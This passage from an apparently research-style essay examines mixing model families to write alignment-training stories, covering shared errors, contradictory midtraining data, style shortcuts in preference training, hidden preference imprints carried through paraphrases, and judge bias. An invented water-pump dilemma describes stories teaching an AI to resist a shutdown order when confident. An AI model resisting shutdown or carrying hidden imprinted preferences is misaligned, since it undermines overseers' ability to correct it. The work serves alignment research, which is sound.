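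Shared errors don't show that capable models share values, because an error requires a correct answer and many conflicts between values have none. Two models could give the same wrong date for a treaty but disagree about whether an AI system should reveal a secret. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the measurable variation in a model's behaviour across situations was specific to that model rather than shared with the others. The model-specific share was about 4% for which subjects a model found difficult and as much as 97% for whether it followed company policy when acting as an agent. These figures are upper limits, but they show that models can find the same subjects difficult and still act differently.

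*Utility Engineering* (2025) provides more direct evidence about values. It reports that models' stated preferences also become more alike as capability increases. The models it tested are now old, though, and the marshmallow results show that recent models can still differ sharply on a specific behaviour.

Shared errors can still harm a story corpus. Every family might give the same false account of what an AI system can know about its own workings, and a model from one family might then miss the error when checking another's drafts. Goel and colleagues found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled the judges' own, even after controlling for accuracy. Using an editor model from a different company therefore doesn't guarantee an independent check.

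### Are two brands two sources?

Developers train on overlapping collections of web text, which increasingly include text written by earlier models. One model's character can spread this way. Sydney's conversations and articles about it circulated online and entered the training data of later models. Several developers' models can now imitate Sydney when told only "You are Sydney".

Similar training in what makes a good answer may add to the resemblance. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions. The training narrowed each model's range of values but moved different models in different directions, so it can make each family more uniform without making the families identical. Goel and colleagues also found that the link between capability and shared mistakes was stronger in instruction-trained models.

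Some models learn directly from another company's model. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer as their maker, most often OpenAI. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) describes models that identified themselves as Claude. Such a claim suggests that a model learned from another but doesn't prove it, because a model can pick up the name from web pages or hallucinate it. Wording can offer a similar clue. When Sun and colleagues gave their classifier text from a model it had not been trained on, it tended to attribute the text to ChatGPT.

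Training one model on another's text doesn't give them the same weights. The two models could therefore count as separate sources of hidden imprints, but as much less than two separate sources of wording and values.

Outsiders sometimes can't tell how closely two models are related. Kim and colleagues compared Google's text-unicorn with Writer's Palmyra X V3. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on those they chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the models. A developer who bought stories from both might be paying twice for effectively one source. Comparing the models' wrong answers before ordering would reveal the overlap, even if neither company explained it.

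### An invented shutdown dilemma

In this invented example, three generators each write 1,000 stories from the same brief. In the brief, an AI system runs the water pumps in a mountain town. Before a storm, an engineer orders it to shut down for an inspection, but the system has good evidence that she has misread a gauge. The brief asks for stories in which the AI explains its objection and then shuts down.

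Suppose first that the generators reach different decisions. Generator A's AI objects and then shuts down, as the brief asks. Generator B's AI keeps the pumps running until a second engineer confirms the order. Generator C's AI shuts down without mentioning the gauge. A third of the stories in the pooled corpus follow the brief.

Pooling here produces a mixture of three rules rather than a compromise between them, and the contradiction causes problems of its own. But the developer could easily find the disagreement by reading a few stories from each generator. They would see that the brief was unclear or that two of the generators had not followed it, and could replace those two generators' stories.

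Now suppose that in all three generators' stories, the AI keeps the pumps running and turns out to be right when the storm comes. All 3,000 stories then teach the student to resist a shutdown when it is confident. The effective number of generators for this verdict is one, so neither comparing the families nor consensus distillation would help. Only someone who checked the stories against the brief would notice the problem.

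If all three had followed the brief instead, their agreement would have been welcome. Agreement between families can't show whether a verdict is right.

### What could people add?

Mixing model families can't reduce a habit below its rate in the family that shows it least. When Jalal-Kamali told six models to leave ethical considerations out, all of them mostly complied, from 65% for Claude to 96% for Qwen. If those rates held in stories, no mixture of the six could bring compliance below 65%. Mixing current models also couldn't remove the mistakes they all make or, on the evidence so far, their habits of stating the moral and resolving the ending.

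The models' shared ranking of values is less obviously a fault. On a standard questionnaire, the models in Huang and colleagues' study ranked self-direction, concern for all people and benevolence above power, achievement and tradition. The average person in the study had similar priorities. A mixture of models may therefore represent the average person well but leave out people who put tradition or security first, which matters if the AI characters are meant to serve them too.

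Human writers could supply views that don't come from any model. Existing fiction is a poor source of these, because so much of it features the hostile machines that the new stories are meant to counter. Newly commissioned writing has to be checked, because some contributors will use a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected this had happened when they tried to collect human metaphors.

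People would help more by deciding the verdicts before any model starts writing than by adding their own stories. In the example, adding 300 correct human stories to the 3,000 faulty ones would raise the correct share only to 9%. People could instead write 200 dilemmas, each with a decision and the reasons for it. Each of five model families could then write 12 stories from each dilemma, giving 12,000 in all. In Tice and colleagues' corpus, Claude had the role proposed here for people.

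The models would still supply the wording and tone, and could undermine a decision by making the character who carries it out seem foolish. The human writers would have biases too, especially if they all came from one company or country. A developer would need writers who disagree about the hard cases, and would then have to choose which answers the stories should teach.

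## What does mixing cost in consistency?

Even when people settle the verdicts in advance, five model families will write them into stories differently. The stories may contradict each other about how an AI system should behave, and some families' stories may teach less than others'. The student may also link a kind of conduct to the style of the family that wrote about it, instead of to the situation. A developer can limit these problems with a shared brief, a shared outline, or one model that edits or judges every story, though that model can leave its own imprint.

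### Contradictory lessons

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* that a small amount of contradictory text can undo what a model has learned. They invented a sea-trading world in which AI clerks assign crews to voyages. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter, with rules such as favouring the crew that has had the fewest voyages this year. Another described clerks who always pick the cheapest crew. They midtrained copies of GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters) on 190 million tokens from one set or the other, then fine-tuned each copy on 8,192 assignments in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest.

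In tests where the charter's choice was not the cheapest crew, the charter-trained copy followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, replaced by ones in which the clerk chose the cheapest crew over the charter's choice, and the rate fell to 13%. The reverse change reduced how often the profit-trained copy chose the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%.

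The 2% probably had so much influence because the other examples fitted either motive and so didn't contradict it. Nothing contradicted the stories about insults in *Story Imprinting* either. A mixed corpus could have this problem too, because few stories include a hard case. If only 300 of 12,000 stories include a disputed shutdown order, those 300 may determine how the student treats one. Even balanced contradictions somewhat weakened the motives learned in midtraining, when 10% of the examples favoured each motive and the rest fitted both.

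In these experiments the contradiction came during fine-tuning, the last stage of training, which closely resembled the test. Contradictory stories within one corpus would have less of an advantage over the others, so a 2% share might do much less damage. Baines and colleagues designed their documents to agree about the target content, but they took that principle from earlier work and didn't compare consistent and inconsistent sets of documents in their main experiments.

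Some student models are also more sensitive to contrary examples than others. When Baines and colleagues repeated an experiment from *Model Spec Midtraining*, making 2% of the examples contrary raised a Qwen2.5 model's misalignment rate from 6% to 31%. At 20%, the rate reached 67%, the same as for a model with neither the midtraining nor the training on good conduct. A Qwen3 model returned to its own baseline only when 80% of the examples were contrary.

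In conversation, the charter-trained copy that had switched to the cheapest crew still explained and endorsed the charter about as readily as the copy that followed it. A developer who mixes families would therefore have to test what the student does in the disputed cases, because asking about its principles might not reveal the damage.

### Uneven stories

A student may also learn more from one family's stories than from another's. The main evidence against this is *BeyondWeb* (2025), a DatologyAI study of rewriting web pages as training text. It reports that rewritten pages were about equally useful whichever family the rewriting model came from, and that a better model did not reliably produce better text. Larger rewriters helped up to about 3 billion parameters, with little gain beyond that.

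The method of generating text clearly affected the student's average score on 14 tests of general ability. The student averaged 46.2% when a model continued web documents and 50.4% with DatologyAI's full set of rewriting methods. Improving the brief may therefore be worth more effort than choosing between model families.

A rewriter starts with a page that already contains the facts, but the writer of a story has to decide what the AI system does and why. The 14 tests also covered subjects such as science and common sense, not values. So the result suggests that most model families can write text a student model learns from easily, but it doesn't show that their stories would teach good conduct equally well.

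Baines and colleagues' charter experiment shows how much content can matter. Seven of the charter's clauses could decide which crew got a voyage, but the fine-tuning examples relied on only five. Midtraining on the charter documents raised the rate at which GLM followed the other two clauses from 19% to 53%, and a Gemma model's rate from 26% to 37%. Both models gained less when the researchers replaced the documents that worked through cases under those two clauses with the same amount of general description. A model family whose stories describe an honest AI system without showing it make a difficult choice might teach less, however good its prose.

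### When style gives away the answer

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, give the most direct warning about safety data from several models. They trained six small models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on preference data, in which every prompt has a chosen answer and a rejected one. For each pair, their method, direct preference optimization, minimises

−log σ(β(c − r)).

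Here c is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer, and r is the corresponding amount for the rejected answer. β is a positive constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because only the difference between c and r matters, the student can succeed by learning anything that separates chosen answers from rejected ones, even if it has nothing to do with safety.

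Wang and colleagues kept the same 10,000 prompts and varied the source of the answers. A separate scoring model picked the answers described as best or worst in the table. They then sent each student model 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o graded the replies, and a simpler measure counted those without a standard refusal phrase. The table gives averages for the six students, and lower figures mean safer replies.

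| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Harmful, according to GPT-4o | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's | Student's own | 54% | 77% |
| A larger model's | Student's own | 55% | 85% |
| Best from six small models | Worst from the same six | 28% | 63% |
| Best from all eleven models | Worst from the same eleven | 22% | 36% |
| Student's own best | Student's own worst | 14% | 54% |

GPT-4o graded the students that learned only from their own answers as the safest. The source of the data made little difference to general ability. When students were trained on similar data built from everyday prompts, each student's average score on five standard tests varied by no more than two percentage points depending on the source.

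The evidence against using a large pool of models is weaker than that against pairing a stronger model's answers with the student's own. The pool of eleven models tied with or beat self-generated answers on the refusal-phrase measure for every student. Self-generated answers did better on GPT-4o's grades for every student. With only 100 requests each, however, the gap is clearly larger than chance for just the two Llama models.

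Wang and colleagues think the students exploited differences in style. When GPT-4o wrote every chosen answer and the student wrote every rejected one, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps. A simple classifier could also tell the two kinds of answer apart almost perfectly. The student could therefore have learned to write like GPT-4o without learning what to refuse.

The cue was hard to remove. In a similar set where the chosen answers were ones people had preferred, the attack rate was 51%. It was 49% after the researchers matched the answers' lengths, 60% after they cleaned up the formatting, and 53% after they matched the answers' relevance. The safest students came from pairs that were moderately easy to tell apart, so making the pairs as similar as possible isn't the solution either. Nearly identical answers may contain too little to learn from.

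Ordinary training on stories has no rejected answers. The loss for each story is −log p, where p is the probability the student gives to the text, so the student improves only by predicting the stories better. Preferring one family's style to another's doesn't lower the loss further. Even with preference pairs, the number of models doesn't seem to have been the main problem. The pool of eleven models did much better than GPT-4o paired with the student, probably because any model's answer could be either the chosen or the rejected one.

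A related shortcut could still appear in plain text if different model families write stories with different lessons. Suppose one family writes all the stories in which the AI system obeys, and another writes all those in which it objects. A student model that can recognize each family's style from the opening could then predict the decision without learning which circumstances call for an objection. Baines and colleagues' pipeline avoids this because the same model wrote both the charter version and the profit version of each planned document. A developer who trains on pairs of good and bad stories should likewise use the same model to write both stories in each pair.

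### Working from one plan

Baines and colleagues' pipeline also included several measures to keep the model families consistent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra planned each document's title, audience and content. Four models then wrote the first batches: GPT-5.6 Luna (45% of the documents), Gemini 3.7 Flash (25%), GPT-5.6 Terra (15%) and GLM-5.3 Flash (15%). Each prompt contained the full rule, a part of it to illustrate, and the instruction "Consistency matters more than literary polish." The models could invent logs, deadlines and approvals for realism, but these could not affect which crew got the voyage.

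Each model criticised and rewrote its own draft. Terra then rejected any document that misstated the rule or introduced another reason for choosing a crew, and a program removed duplicates and documents that were too short. These checks discarded 19% of the drafts in the first batches and 24% in later ones.

OpenAI's two models wrote 60% of the drafts in the first batches, so the four generators were only as varied as about 2.2 independent families, even if the families' errors are unrelated.

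The charter was also unusually easy to check because it specifies exactly one correct crew whenever any crew qualifies. A brief that requires honesty leaves much more to interpretation, which is another reason to settle the decision in each dilemma before any model starts writing.

A shared outline can prevent more contradictions by fixing the events too. But it also removes some of the variety that the families were meant to provide, and it spreads the plots the planner tends to produce through the whole corpus. Baines and colleagues partly avoided this by giving the planner only a 52-word description of the setting, so it could not work either rule into the titles or topics. But a story planner usually has to be given the lesson. The human-written dilemmas proposed earlier are a compromise, because each family could still choose the setting, the supporting characters and how the story unfolds.

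### One editor for every story

A developer could instead have one model rewrite all the stories in a consistent style, but every story would then expose the student to that model's habits.

Those habits can include a hidden imprint. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had Claude write 1,000 factual sentences unrelated to animals. A copy of GPT-4.1 nano, prompted to love a particular animal, paraphrased each sentence many times, and another model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning. The researchers then trained a second copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and compared it with a control trained on paraphrases from a copy without the animal prompt.

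When the paraphrasing model had been told to love dolphins, the student chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the control did. The gain was 11.1 points for eagles and only 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves. There was no clear effect for owls.

In another test, the effect persisted even though the sentences insulted the animal, for example by calling dolphins vicious bullies. The paraphrases kept the insults, but the students' preference still rose by 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. So an editor might preserve every event and judgment in a story and still change the student's preferences, and checking that the edits were faithful would not reveal the change.

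In this experiment, Gisler and colleagues used the same model as paraphraser and student, planted a strong preference, and did not test other model families. Blank and colleagues found that a single steering vector carried the preference in their paraphrasing experiment with Llama, which fits their view that the effect depends on a shared base model.

The editor's base therefore deserves as much attention as the generators' bases. If four families unrelated to the student write a corpus and a model with the student's base rewrites it, the rewriting introduces into every story a source of hidden imprints that the developer had avoided in the generators. Anthropic's editing step would carry this risk if the Claude model that edits has the same base as the one being trained.

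An editor that only comments on the drafts is safer. It could point out that the AI character has hidden a mistake, and the original generator could revise the story. The editor would still influence the content, but it would write none of the text that the student trains on.

### One judge for every story

A judge that only accepts or rejects drafts may still favour drafts from certain models, even though it writes none of the text. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate student model on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the students against one another.

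The leakage score measures how much each judge favours the student model trained on that judge's answers. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60%, while Gemini gives that student 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's 60% is 20% above that. The score is the average of this 20% and the equivalent figure for Gemini and its student.

| Judges compared | Mistral students | Qwen students |
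|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The bias was large in both comparisons with Gemini but almost absent between GPT-4o and Llama. This may be because GPT-4o and Llama rate stories similarly. If so, a Llama judge would not be an independent check on stories by GPT-4o.

Li and colleagues also replaced part of one generator's answers with answers from many other models, keeping the total at 30,000. The judges' bias grew with that generator's share. This is modest evidence for pooling, because whatever trait triggered a judge's bias toward its own student became weaker as other models supplied more of the training text.

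These judges compared finished students and did not select training text, but a judge may well favor the same features in a draft. Suppose five families write equal numbers of stories, and the judge accepts 90% of its own family's drafts and 60% of the others'. Its family's share of the corpus then rises from 20% to 27%. If the judge instead picks the best of five drafts for each brief and chooses its own family's 40% of the time, the share rises from 20% to 40%.

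The bias was strongest on subjective questions, so a developer could reduce it by asking narrow questions with definite answers, such as whether the AI character told the engineer about the gauge. A judge asked which story is best has more room to rely on its own preferences.

The choice of judge matters again when the developer tests the results. In the experiment proposed earlier, with five single-family students and one mixed student, a judge from one of the five families might overrate the student trained on that family's stories. It would be better to use a judge from a sixth family, or to use several judges and report their scores separately.

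### Checking five generators

Each added family also means more stories to check. Suppose 1% of a family's stories teach the wrong lesson. To have a 95% chance of finding one, a reader has to check about 300 of that family's stories. With five families, that comes to about 1,500. If the reader checks only 300 stories from the whole corpus, or 60 per family, the chance of catching a fault that only one family has falls to about 45%.

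Each new release of a generator requires repeating some of this work, since models from the same family can behave quite differently. Refusals are also a problem because if one family won't write about a dangerous situation, the student's only examples of that situation will be in the other families' styles.

The developer also needs permission to train on each model's output. A provider's terms may restrict this, particularly if the student would compete with the provider's own models, and open-weight models have their own licences. With five families from five companies, the developer has to check five sets of terms and recheck them as they change. If one company refuses permission after the stories are finished, the developer has to remove that family's stories and either accept a smaller corpus or replace them with stories from another family.

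Gisler and colleagues suggest that tracking where generated text comes from may help when inspecting the text does not. For a mixed corpus, that means recording which model planned, wrote, edited and judged each story. The developer can then withdraw one model's stories without discarding the rest, although a student model that has already trained on them would need retraining.
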